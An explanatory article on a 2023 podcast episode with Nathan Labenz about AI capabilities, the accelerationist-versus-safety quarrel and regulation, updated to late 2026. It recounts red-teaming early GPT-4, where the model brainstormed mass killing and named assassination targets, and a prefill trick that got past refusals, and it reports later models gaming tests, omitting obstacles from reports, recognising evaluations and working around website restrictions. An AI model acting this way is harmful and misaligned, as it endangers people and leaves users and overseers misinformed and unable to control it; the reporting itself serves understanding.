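# Nathan Labenz on AI breakthroughs and the split between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

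## What is this episode, and who was arguing with whom?

In episode #177 of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, released on 24 January 2024, Rob Wiblin interviews Nathan Labenz, an American AI entrepreneur. Wiblin is head of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The two discuss what artificial intelligence could do at the end of 2023 and the growing quarrel between people who feared the technology and people who wanted more of it faster. The episode runs for about two hours and 47 minutes.

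This episode is the second half of a long conversation. In his introduction to the first half, episode #176, which 80,000 Hours released just before Christmas, Wiblin gives the recording date as 27 November 2023 and explains that Labenz had too much to say for one episode. The second half fits that date, because Labenz mentions the recent meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, which took place in mid-November, and a thread he had just posted about the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. When Labenz talks about "the last couple of weeks", he means November. Listeners in late January were therefore hearing a two-month-old account of a field that he thought nobody could keep up with.

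### Nathan Labenz

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and then created several technology products. The one he stayed with, Waymark, uses generative AI to make video advertisements from a written description. He was its chief executive until 2022, when he began leading its AI research and development. In 2023 he began hosting *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast of interviews with AI researchers and founders.

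He calls his work AI scouting, by which he means using current systems and reading about them to find out what they can and cannot do. He says a scout tries to give the generals a clear picture but is not the general. The argument for having more scouts is mainly the volume of research. Labenz told Wiblin in the first 80,000 Hours episode that the monthly count of AI papers had nearly doubled in a year, after several earlier doublings. He thought he had avoided major blind spots through 2022 and perhaps into early 2023, but that no individual could do so any longer. He describes himself as a lifelong libertarian and, on AI, an "adoption accelerationist", so he did not come to the subject looking for things to regulate.

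### Episode #176 and the early GPT-4

Much of the first episode is about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Labenz had access months earlier. OpenAI was still a small business in 2022 (he puts that year's revenue at $25 million to $30 million), and it gave early access to Waymark, a customer with a record of useful feedback. Labenz then asked to join the red team, the group that tries to make a system behave badly before release, dropped his other work and tested the model for two months. OpenAI had trained this version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people score highly. But it had trained only for helpfulness, so the model had not been taught to treat vile requests differently from decent ones. When Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible, the model started brainstorming. When he played an anti-AI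 radical and kept pushing, it suggested targeted assassination and named people, with reasons for each. OpenAI later gave the testers a "Safety" edition, which refused the blunt question about mass killing but answered as before when Labenz started its reply with a couple of agreeable words.

Labenz did not think this model could do catastrophic harm, even in its rawest form, but he worried about the next one. OpenAI's staff told him they had a plan for keeping control but could not tell him what it was. He consulted a few friends in the field and, on their advice, went to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz urged this person to try it and to look into whether control was falling behind capability. Soon afterwards the red-team organisers removed him from the programme for talking to outsiders, and the board member told him he had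 been guilty of "indiscretions". This account is Labenz's own recollection, everyone else in it is anonymous, and he concedes that retelling it may have corrupted his memory of the board meeting. His description of the model is better supported, since OpenAI's technical report covers the same version under the name GPT-4 Early.

His opinion of the company then improved a lot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already finished, which Labenz took as a deliberate trial run. He tried his old red-team prompts on ChatGPT the first day and found that breaking the restrictions now took some effort. Altman began to speak publicly about the worst case. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of its computing power. By August Labenz wrote to Wiblin that he could hardly imagine "a much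 better game board". Labenz had seen the ChatGPT improvement for himself, but much of the rest consisted of promises, and he did say that a reasonable effort might still not be adequate.

He still had two complaints. The first was about how GPT-4 responded to a prompt from his red-teaming days, which instructs the model to con someone out of personal information and includes a statement that this is a crime. The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, when a new release refused the most flagrant wording but still complied with a milder one. The second was that OpenAI had made "AGI focus" its first core value. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does most economically valuable work better than most humans. Labenz thought it was close to ideological to pursue AGI so single-mindedly while capabilities were advancing faster than controls.

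He told the story when he did because OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and three people had left the board. Labenz guessed that the directors had lost confidence in Altman as small things added up, such as a board member not hearing how important GPT-4 was. Wiblin warned listeners that this is hard to square with later reporting, in which nearly every party denied that a specific disagreement about safety was behind the firing. He also disclosed that one of the directors, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of 80,000 Hours' fiscal sponsor, and said this had given him no inside information.

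### Effective accelerationism

Labenz and Wiblin use the term "e/acc" throughout the second episode without defining it, so Wiblin explains it to 80,000 Hours listeners in his introduction. It is short for effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that wants AI and other technology built and deployed as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Wiblin says that, depending on whom you ask, it is a meme on Twitter, an attitude in favour of rolling out technology quickly to get the benefits sooner, or excitement at the idea of AI displacing human beings because it will be better than us. People with these very different views can all call themselves e/acc, so someone who uses the label may want cancer drugs sooner without looking forward to being replaced.

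Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, traces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos, who later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is the source of much of the worry about AI. In a live audio discussion in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said he had worked in physics, fell in with a few other anonymous accounts, and bonded with them over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". Hostility to the safety camp was therefore part of e/acc from the beginning. By late 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had taken an interest. Jezos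 was still anonymous when Labenz and Wiblin recorded the episode. Fortune (2023) reported that Forbes identified him the following month as Guillaume Verdon, founder of an AI hardware startup.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, the founders Jezos and bayeslord start from thermodynamics. They borrow the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings, and they take life to have emerged from this process. On this view, growth is what the universe was doing anyway. The physics may or may not hold up, but it is a weak reason to do anything, because a tendency in matter doesn't establish what is good.

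A better argument needs no physics. One participant in *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes most of the movement as people who simply like new technology and expect it to lengthen and improve lives. To them, someone who wants to slow AI down looks like someone who would have stalled penicillin. They think a rogue AI so unlikely that the lives saved by going fast swamp the expected deaths. (The same discussion contains the opposite reading, that many in e/acc care more about AI as humanity's successor.)

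The penicillin argument can be put as a sum. Suppose a delay would cost B lives through cures that arrive late, and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills N people by an amount d. Then the delay is a mistake, counting only people now alive, when

B > d × N

If N is everyone alive, about eight billion people, and the delay lowers the risk by one in ten thousand, the right-hand side is 800,000 lives. Better medicine could plausibly save more than that. If the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the figure is 80 million, which is more than the number of people who die in a year. A one-year delay would then be worth it even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. The result therefore depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured.

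Accelerationists' second argument is that people learn what a technology does by building it, and that fear is a poor guide in the meantime. The New Atlantis essay fairly notes that both founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which their opponents often miss. The founders would rather call this work reliability engineering, and they object to letting frightened people decide the pace.

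### The safety camp

The people on the other side think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but agree on little else. The mildest position, which Labenz credits to OpenAI, is that the government should watch the few projects that use the most computing power and leave researchers, small models and application developers alone. Others want outside testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, went further in an open letter of March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The strictest view, which Wiblin associates with the writer Erik Hoel, is that humanity should refuse to build such systems forever. Wiblin rejects this view, and told Labenz in the first 80,000 Hours episode that a permanent refusal would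 be "selfish and parochial", given how much value advanced minds might bring into the universe.

Accelerationists call the whole range of safety advocates "decels", which obscures the fact that some of the people most worried about AI were also building it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

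Labenz argues for caution about as well as anyone in either episode. Humans developed abilities other animals lacked, and mammoths, Neanderthals and most of the large animals outside Africa died out. He sees no reason to expect a more capable AI to treat us better. The precedent can't show how likely AI is to do similar harm, since nobody designed or trained humans to look after mammoths. But Labenz's red-team experience suggests that training an AI to behave well is hard. GPT-4 became powerful without becoming decent, so OpenAI had to add the decency separately, and the first attempt he saw failed within minutes.

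He adds that waiting a couple of years would do little harm. Toby Ord, a philosopher who ranks threats to humanity's survival in *The Precipice*, puts AI first and an engineered pandemic second, with asteroids and supervolcanoes far behind. If Ord is right, a short delay adds little risk of extinction from natural causes. An accelerationist can accept this and still object that people would keep dying of ordinary diseases during those two years. A full assessment has to include both the extinction risks Labenz is considering and the patients in the penicillin argument.

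### What governments did in 2023

Until the federal government got involved that year, the two sides were mostly arguing about hypotheticals. Congress held hearings, and in May Altman told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems. In July OpenAI and other leading developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to let outsiders test their most capable models before release. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Labenz singles out its requirement that developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

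This was among the milder measures the safety camp wanted. Labenz expected perhaps ten companies, maybe fewer, to reach the reporting threshold over the next year or two. When a guest on his podcast complained about the burden, the two worked out that the guest's company could use about a thousand times as much computing before having to report anything. Still, Labenz called the order "kind of the beginning", and people on both sides saw that later rules might require more. Britain had just hosted an international AI safety summit, and the European Union was still settling the text of its AI Act.

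### The episode in order

About an hour of the conversation in #177 is on what AI can do, and about another hour is on the quarrel and regulation. The rest covers present-day harms, weapons and advice. The starting times come from the chapters in the 80,000 Hours transcript.

| Starts at | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0:03:55 | Why more people should find out what AI can do, and which thresholds to watch for |
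| 0:14:49 | Nowcasting (establishing what is already possible) against forecasting; AI agents |
| 0:26:06 | Medicine and protein structure |
| 0:38:04 | Self-driving cars |
| 0:49:50 | What might impress the public next, after ChatGPT |
| 0:58:37 | Robotics |
| 1:05:37 | Why the online argument about AI turned sour |
| 1:38:32 | Whether attacks on all regulation will produce more of it |
| 2:09:39 | Harms from existing systems: scams, artificial friends, face recognition by police |
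| 2:29:41 | Autonomous weapons |
| 2:35:06 | How to keep up with the field in a couple of hours a week |
| 2:41:34 | Closing advice: the public should use the tools, and laboratory staff should keep asking whether they want what they are building |

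## What could AI do in late 2023, and how well did Labenz judge it?

Labenz puts most of his effort into nowcasting, which means working out what AI can already do rather than forecasting what it will do later, because he thinks many people are wrong about the present. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that "what they think is the future is actually here". Someone who thinks AI agents are decades away needs to see one working, even clumsily, rather than hear a forecast. Labenz expects that seeing one will leave them with more respect for the technology and a little fear of what comes next.

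He also thinks people are missing out on useful applications of AI. In Detroit, where he lives, working out which benefits people qualify for is a big problem, and city staff can't give the case files enough attention. A language model could screen every file and pass the likely cases to a person.

Wiblin sees the appeal of studying the present, because anyone can check a claim about it, whereas a claim about language models in 2027 is a guess. But he warns against stopping there, because some people look at GPT-4, decide that it can do only minor harm, and conclude that AI is nothing to worry about. Labenz replies that he isn't against forecasting, and that understanding the present better should improve forecasts. He says decision makers ought to project forward, but what AI can already do is enough to make everyone else pay attention.

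A working example can refute the claim that AI can't do something, but showing how fast AI is improving takes at least two examples from different dates. An example only helps if it is described accurately, since an enthusiast's exaggeration misleads people too. Several of Labenz's main examples come from published papers, so readers can check how accurate he was.

### Medicine

Labenz told Wiblin that doctors preferred the answers of Google's Med-PaLM 2 to other doctors' answers on eight of nine measures, which is correct. He also said that the model was multimodal, able to take in X-rays, tissue slides and genetic data as well as text, but that list of inputs belongs to a different model.

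Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tested Med-PaLM 2 on written questions only. For each of 1,066 medical questions of the kind the public asks, physicians compared the model's answer with a physician's, without knowing which was which. The raters favoured the model on measures such as reasoning, omissions and likelihood of harm, but the physicians' answers were better at leaving out inaccurate or irrelevant material. The model's answers were also much longer, with a median of 794 characters against 337.5 for physicians on a smaller set of 140 questions, and the researchers concede that length may have helped it. The physicians who wrote answers had unlimited time and could look things up, but they had no patient or clinical scenario to write for.

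Labenz called most of the margins narrow and said it would be fair to round the result to a tie. That understates the model's lead in the head-to-head comparison, where raters thought it better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. "Tie" better describes a separate test, in which physicians scored answers to the 140 questions one by one and rated the two sources about equally.

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023) describes the multimodal model, Med-PaLM M, which handles text, medical images and genomic data. Clinicians compared its reports on 246 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and preferred the model's in at most 40.5% of cases. That is impressive for one general system, but it doesn't show the model outperforming radiologists. Labenz merged the two models and so described a single AI that reads scans and beats doctors, when neither model had done both.

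He made a similar mistake about GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. He said it had outperformed people across 69 clinicopathological conferences, which are difficult hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes with a final diagnosis. *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) includes those cases, but its comparison with people comes from a separate test of 934 multiple-choice picture puzzles from the journal. GPT-4V got 61% right, against 49% for the people who had answered them online. Those people were probably doctors and trainees, though some may have been guessing.

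The 69 conferences had no human score. A physician checked whether the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list of possibilities, and it did in 80% of cases when the model had only the text. When the researchers added the images, the figure fell to 58%. The puzzle results also suggest that GPT-4V handled text better than images. It did worse than people when the caption was little more than "What is the diagnosis?", but did better than them as captions became more informative. The paper's later title, *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, fits this pattern better than the original.

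Labenz knew about the weakness, because later in the conversation he mentions that an image can make an answer worse when it should help. He was also right that the model did equally well across skin tones. Memorised answers don't seem to explain its score, since it got 76% on the 41 puzzles from 2023, after its training data ended.

He hoped that AI would answer patients' questions and a human doctor would sign off on treatment. To do that, the doctor needs to be able to follow the model's reasoning. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and Zhou, 2024) found that GPT-4V roughly matched physicians on multiple-choice accuracy but gave flawed rationales. A doctor who relied on those rationales could approve a right answer for a wrong reason and would have trouble spotting wrong answers.

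### A simulated hand

Labenz's best example of GPT-4 outperforming experts came from robotics. To teach a robot by trial and error, a programmer writes code called a reward function that scores each attempt, and the robot learns to do more of whatever scores well. Suppose a full spin of a pen earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A hand moving at random will almost never spin the pen, so it keeps scoring 0 and learns nothing. This is called the sparse reward problem. Experts get around it by awarding partial credit, but choosing what should earn credit is hard.

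Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 choose. One of its reward functions, for turning an object to a target position, was

total reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × speed penalty

Here "rotation" measures how near the object is to the target angle, "closeness" measures how near the fingertips are to the object, and the penalty applies above a set speed.

GPT-4 needed several rounds to write a good function. The researchers gave it the simulator's code and a description of the task, and it wrote 16 candidates. A simulated robot trained on each one. GPT-4 then received a report on how the best candidate had worked and wrote 16 more. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, it wrote 400 candidates for each task. The winning functions beat the expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks.

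Labenz reported this result correctly, and he had some reason to call it a possible insight. Scores from most of GPT-4's functions correlated only weakly with those from the experts' functions. In a few cases the correlation was negative, and GPT-4's functions still worked significantly better. But he didn't mention that the pen spinning took place in a simulator, so a listener would probably have pictured a physical hand. He also left out that GPT-4's first attempts were worse than the experts' and that it overtook them through repeated testing. GPT-4 beat the experts with the help of a fast simulator, so the result is weaker evidence about GPT-4's own judgement. Wiblin's description of it as "insight-adjacent" seems about right.

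### Chemistry

Labenz described a GPT-4 agent from Carnegie Mellon University that could take a request for aspirin and have a laboratory produce a physical sample. The journal version of this work, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), came out about three weeks after the recording. It includes aspirin only in a planning test, in which models wrote procedures for seven well-known compounds and the researchers graded the text.

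The agent physically made the products of two standard reactions that join molecules together. It looked the reactions up online, calculated the quantities and wrote code for a robot that handles liquids. The code contained a wrong command name, so the agent consulted the robot's documentation and corrected it. Chemical analysis then confirmed that both products had formed. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

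Labenz named the wrong substance, but GPT-4 agents could turn a request into a physical product. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox et al., 2024) describes another such agent, ChemCrow, which planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Labenz also rejected the Twitter slogan that AI "can do science". He pointed out that following established chemistry is a long way from coming up with a good hypothesis for a new cancer drug.

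Labenz says he mostly goes to Twitter first for AI news, and his mistakes are typical of someone following a field that quickly. Most of them overstated what AI could do. Sceptics who thought GPT-4 couldn't plan a chemical reaction or write expert robotics code were still wrong, but his account would have misled a hospital manager deciding whether to use GPT-4V on scans.

### The price of a click

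When asked what might impress the public next, Labenz picked GPT-4V, partly because he expected it to improve web agents, which operate websites for a user. The startup MultiOn had just shown an agent passing California's online driving test. Until then, most agents had worked without vision, so they had to read each page's HTML, which modern web software fills with clutter.

By Labenz's figures, filling the whole context window of GPT-4 Turbo (the most text it can take in at once) cost over a dollar, and an agent might have to do this to decide on a single click. A cent paid for 12 screenshots. Taking the text at exactly a dollar, the ratio is

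$1 ÷ ($0.01 ÷ 12) = 1,200

An agent that needs 50 clicks to book a flight would spend $50 reading the pages as code, or about four cents reading them as pictures. This is the extreme case, because most pages don't fill the context window. For a page that fills a tenth of it, code costs 120 times as much as a picture, close to Labenz's estimate of "a couple orders of magnitude".

Agents that look at the screen did arrive. In *Is AI Stalling Out?*, an October 2025 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz counts general computer use among the big advances since GPT-4. He describes a coding agent from Replit that tests the app it has built by opening it in a browser and using vision. The saving mattered less by then because GPT-5, by his estimate, cost about 95% less than GPT-4 for the same amount of text. His other argument, that people design web pages to be looked at, has held up better.

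His guess about public excitement was less accurate. In the same conversation, he complains that people have come to take such advances for granted because they arrived gradually over many releases.

### The thresholds

In 2023 Labenz also listed things AI had not yet done, or had barely begun to do, that he wanted people to notice as soon as they happened.

| Threshold | Labenz in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
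|---|---|---|
| Deceiving its own user | He never saw it while testing GPT-4, but knew of some early reports | Crossed; developers have reduced it without eliminating it |
| Original discoveries | "Precious few" from general systems | Crossed, most clearly in mathematics |
| Situational awareness | Not seen so far | Partly crossed: models show signs of recognising tests |
| Goals of its own | Models "just do what we tell them" | Not clearly crossed, though models overstep while pursuing the goals people give them |
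| Long autonomous tasks | Possible, "but just not super well" | Crossed for some large software projects; unreliable in other professional work |

The change is greatest for discoveries, where recent results are more than insight-adjacent. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. In November an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

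Deception is harder to define. By October 2025 Labenz was describing models that learn to game their training, such as versions of Claude that write software tests which pass whether or not the software works. Those tests mislead users when the software is broken. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It is debatable whether such omissions count as deception, but they leave the user misinformed.

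Situational awareness makes all such results harder to interpret. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Labenz noted in 2025 that models' written reasoning increasingly included remarks about being tested. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of this.

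In his 2023 list, Labenz treats an AI developing its own goals as a major warning sign. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) suggests that a model can cause trouble without them. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. A model can do this by pursuing an assigned task too hard, so someone who watches only for such goals would miss it.

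The evidence on long tasks is mixed. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task from its own research work. Translating a program is a relatively easy test because the old version shows what the new one should do.

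Labenz also mentioned that the founder of the AI company Inflection had proposed testing whether an AI could make a million dollars online. Labenz thought this a bit ambitious and would have set a lower bar. Programming skill alone wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also have to find something that strangers want to buy.

### Was progress slowing down?

Two years after the interview with Wiblin, Labenz was arguing with people who thought AI had stalled. In *Is AI Slowing Down?* on 14 October 2025, Labenz and Torenberg (2025) responded to the writer Cal Newport, who had argued that bigger models were bringing diminishing returns and that GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4. Labenz shared Newport's worry that students were using AI to avoid mental effort, but thought it had no bearing on whether AI was improving.

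Labenz had two explanations for the disappointment with GPT-5. The first was that OpenAI had released so many models since GPT-4 that people compared GPT-5 with one only a few months old. The second was that a fault at launch sent every question to the weaker of the product's two models, so the first answers many people got really were bad.

His positive evidence was mostly about reasoning. GPT-4 struggled with high-school mathematics, but by 2025 models from several companies had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scores on FrontierMath, a much harder test, rose from about 2% to about 25% in roughly a year. Google's AI co-scientist also proposed the right answer to an open problem in virology, an answer researchers had confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published.

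Labenz conceded to Newport that no law of nature guarantees that making models bigger will keep improving them, and that GPT-5's gains came mainly from further training after the initial stage. OpenAI had built a much bigger model, GPT-4.5, which scored about 65% on a test of obscure facts where earlier models got about 50%. But it cost over ten times as much to use as GPT-5, and OpenAI withdrew it. Labenz took this to mean that the company had found a cheaper way to improve its models, and he expected bigger ones to return.

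His forecast about agents used figures from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, going by the time a person would need. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours. If that length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

2 hours × 2^(t/d)

Labenz assumed a doubling time of four months, "to be a little aggressive". That gives 16 hours, or two working days, after one year, and 128 hours after two years, which is about three working weeks, though he said two. With the slower doubling time he mentioned, seven months, the figures are under seven hours and about 22 hours. The two results differ sixfold after two years, yet both doubling times count as "on trend".

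Labenz was right that progress had not stalled, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show. Newport's narrower point about the initial stage of training also looks weaker now. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (November 2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the error of its base models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Labenz had expected AI's contributions to science to be clear to everyone by 2027 or 2028, so he was too cautious about mathematics. He gave the same dates for undeniable effects on jobs, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

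Language models have incorporated biology more slowly than he suggested. In 2023 he thought developers would soon feed them DNA and protein data on a large scale, as they had done with images. In October 2025 he still described biology models as separate tools, at about the stage image generators had reached a couple of years earlier. Researchers at MIT had used such tools to design new antibiotics, but no single conversational model yet handled both language and proteins in depth.

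Labenz's most useful forecast from 2025 was about how agents would fail. He expected tasks to keep getting longer while developers suppressed each new kind of bad behaviour without fully eliminating it. Someone might then pay a hundred dollars for an AI to do two weeks of work and accept, say, a one in 10,000 chance that it would do them serious harm. OpenAI's November 2026 results fit the first part of this forecast, since improper actions fell but unreported obstacles rose. He also wondered whether the remaining risk would frighten people away from the most capable agents. Anthropic has already pulled back in one respect, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after it found Claude's unintended actions.

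## Why did the argument turn hostile, and did opposing all regulation backfire?

Labenz posted his first Twitter thread in January 2023, in reply to an interview in which Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, described the field as toxic and full of people who hated each other. Labenz answered that he mostly saw enthusiasts and researchers sharing discoveries and cheering each other on. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he tells Wiblin that by November he no longer felt quite that way. Wiblin had noticed a change too. When a stranger invited him to an e/acc gathering in London, he thought he might as well go, but two weeks later going felt like a political statement.

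### What changed in 2023

Labenz suggests the argument turned hostile because "it's starting to get real". Congressional hearings, the White House commitments and the executive order had made AI a political subject, and Americans tend to argue about politics in teams. He isn't very confident in this theory. He also blames a few leaders, especially Andreessen, for setting an aggressive tone.

Wiblin puts more of the blame on Twitter, where a post that attacks an opponent can go viral. He says almost nobody speaks to him with contempt in person. Labenz broadly agrees, but he got plenty of hate on Facebook during the 2016 election, some of it from people he knew, so neither Twitter nor anonymity can fully explain the hostility.

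The timing supports Labenz's explanation. The government's interest in AI grew between January and November 2023, as the conversation got worse. People could like and retweet throughout, so those features can't by themselves explain the change. Twitter could still have made things worse once AI became political, partly by changing who took part. Wiblin suspects that people who can't stand shouting leave, so those who remain mind it less. Labenz saw newcomers arrive looking for an audience. One of them boasted of having "stolen" a competitor's web traffic by publishing AI-written articles under the same titles, and offered to teach others how to do it. Labenz thought the post, which took no position on AI, had millions of views.

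Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Wiblin's theory on party politics in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for users in February 2023 with the latest tweets from the accounts those users followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. The figures for hostility towards the other side were 46% and 38%. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. So ranking by engagement makes a quarrel look angrier, but more than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were angry too.

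The effect on what readers think is smaller. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, adjusted the feeds of 1,256 Twitter users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people more or less partisan hostility moved their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in polarisation. Both experiments measured how feeds affect readers. Wiblin's complaint is also about writers, who may learn to be nasty because nastiness is rewarded, and neither experiment tested that.

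Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis suggests an older cause. During the 2010s the technology industry went from being widely admired to being blamed for loneliness, political strife and Donald Trump's first election. Some of its workers felt remorse and set out to build technology more responsibly. Others came to think the industry had lost its nerve, and e/acc appealed to them. Unlike government interest, this would explain why accelerationists were so angry at other technologists.

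### Raising the alarm

Labenz and Wiblin blame both sides. Labenz thinks some safety advocates have been far too inflammatory, for example by calling Sam Altman a mass murderer. Wiblin admits that he has been rude and snarky online.

The best defence of such language that Labenz knows comes from Erik Hoel, the writer who wants humanity to refuse to build these systems. Hoel argues that most people aren't paying attention to AI, and that strong words get their attention and widen the range of opinions they will take seriously. Labenz prefers to be a scout, but he accepts that somebody also has to raise the alarm. He notes that accelerationists can defend their own strong language the same way, since they are warning that people will talk themselves out of AI as they did out of nuclear power.

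He calls the result a "Moloch problem", a term the blogger Scott Alexander popularised for situations in which everyone makes a defensible choice but the combined result is one nobody wants. Each side has a reason to shout whatever the other does, because the public won't hear it over opponents who are shouting, and it can get more attention than opponents who are quiet. Both sides then end up in a worse conversation.

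Wiblin replies that shouting often doesn't attract attention. He guesses that 90% of the time an aggressive post reaches only the poster's followers and people already absorbed in the subject. If he's right, Hoel's defence applies to a newspaper article or a television interview but not to most tweets, which annoy the other camp without recruiting anyone. Wiblin also finds it heartening that people with real responsibility for AI mostly stay out of these fights. Labenz mentions Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun, two scientists who disagree sharply about the danger and accuse each other of mistakes but seem not to attack each other's character.

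### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Labenz told Wiblin that he agreed with 80% or even 90% of Andreessen's manifesto. That is easy to believe, since much of it is about economic growth, markets and nuclear power, and Labenz is a libertarian who wishes America had more nuclear plants. But he also said that Andreessen had used the term "the enemy" and listed a bunch of people, and Labenz's description of the enemies is wrong.

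In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes near the top of a section called "The Enemy": "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." The enemies he lists include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle. The only individuals he names in that section are writers whose concepts he attacks or borrows, such as Thomas More and Friedrich Nietzsche. The long list of people at the end of the essay is of his "patron saints", beginning with Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

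Labenz still has a point, because some of the ideas Andreessen calls bad describe other people's work. Andreessen includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. Someone who works in trust and safety would reasonably take that personally. Andreessen also says people who hold such ideas suffer from resentment and rage, and promises to help them out of it.

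The harshest line comes earlier, in the part about intelligence, where Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". So both camps had someone accusing the other of killing people, and by similar reasoning. Each side estimates how many people the other's policy might kill, then talks as if the other side intended those deaths. But someone who delays a medicine for fear of a catastrophe, or builds a dangerous system in the hope of curing diseases, may be badly mistaken without being a murderer.

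### The pledge

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, a group of investors promised to do more risk management. On 14 November 2023 Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, announced that more than 35 venture firms and 15 other companies had signed a set of voluntary Responsible AI commitments. The signatories included SoftBank, Bain Capital Ventures, Insight Partners, Lux Capital and the AI company Inflection. They made five promises:

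1. to take responsibility for AI seriously and set up oversight of it inside each company;
2. to document their systems and be open about them to an "appropriate" degree;
3. to think ahead about what good and harm a product might do;
4. to test their products and have them audited;
5. to keep improving them as feedback comes in.

Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that Taneja co-founded, drew up the list with feedback from the US Department of Commerce. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing* reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended the launch and argued that commitments couldn't come only from the biggest AI companies. A preview in Fortune (2023) had mentioned disclosing safety evaluations, which is more specific than "appropriate" transparency. Nobody would enforce the commitments, but the nonprofit's director said in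 InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* that he expected founders and investors to hold each other to them.

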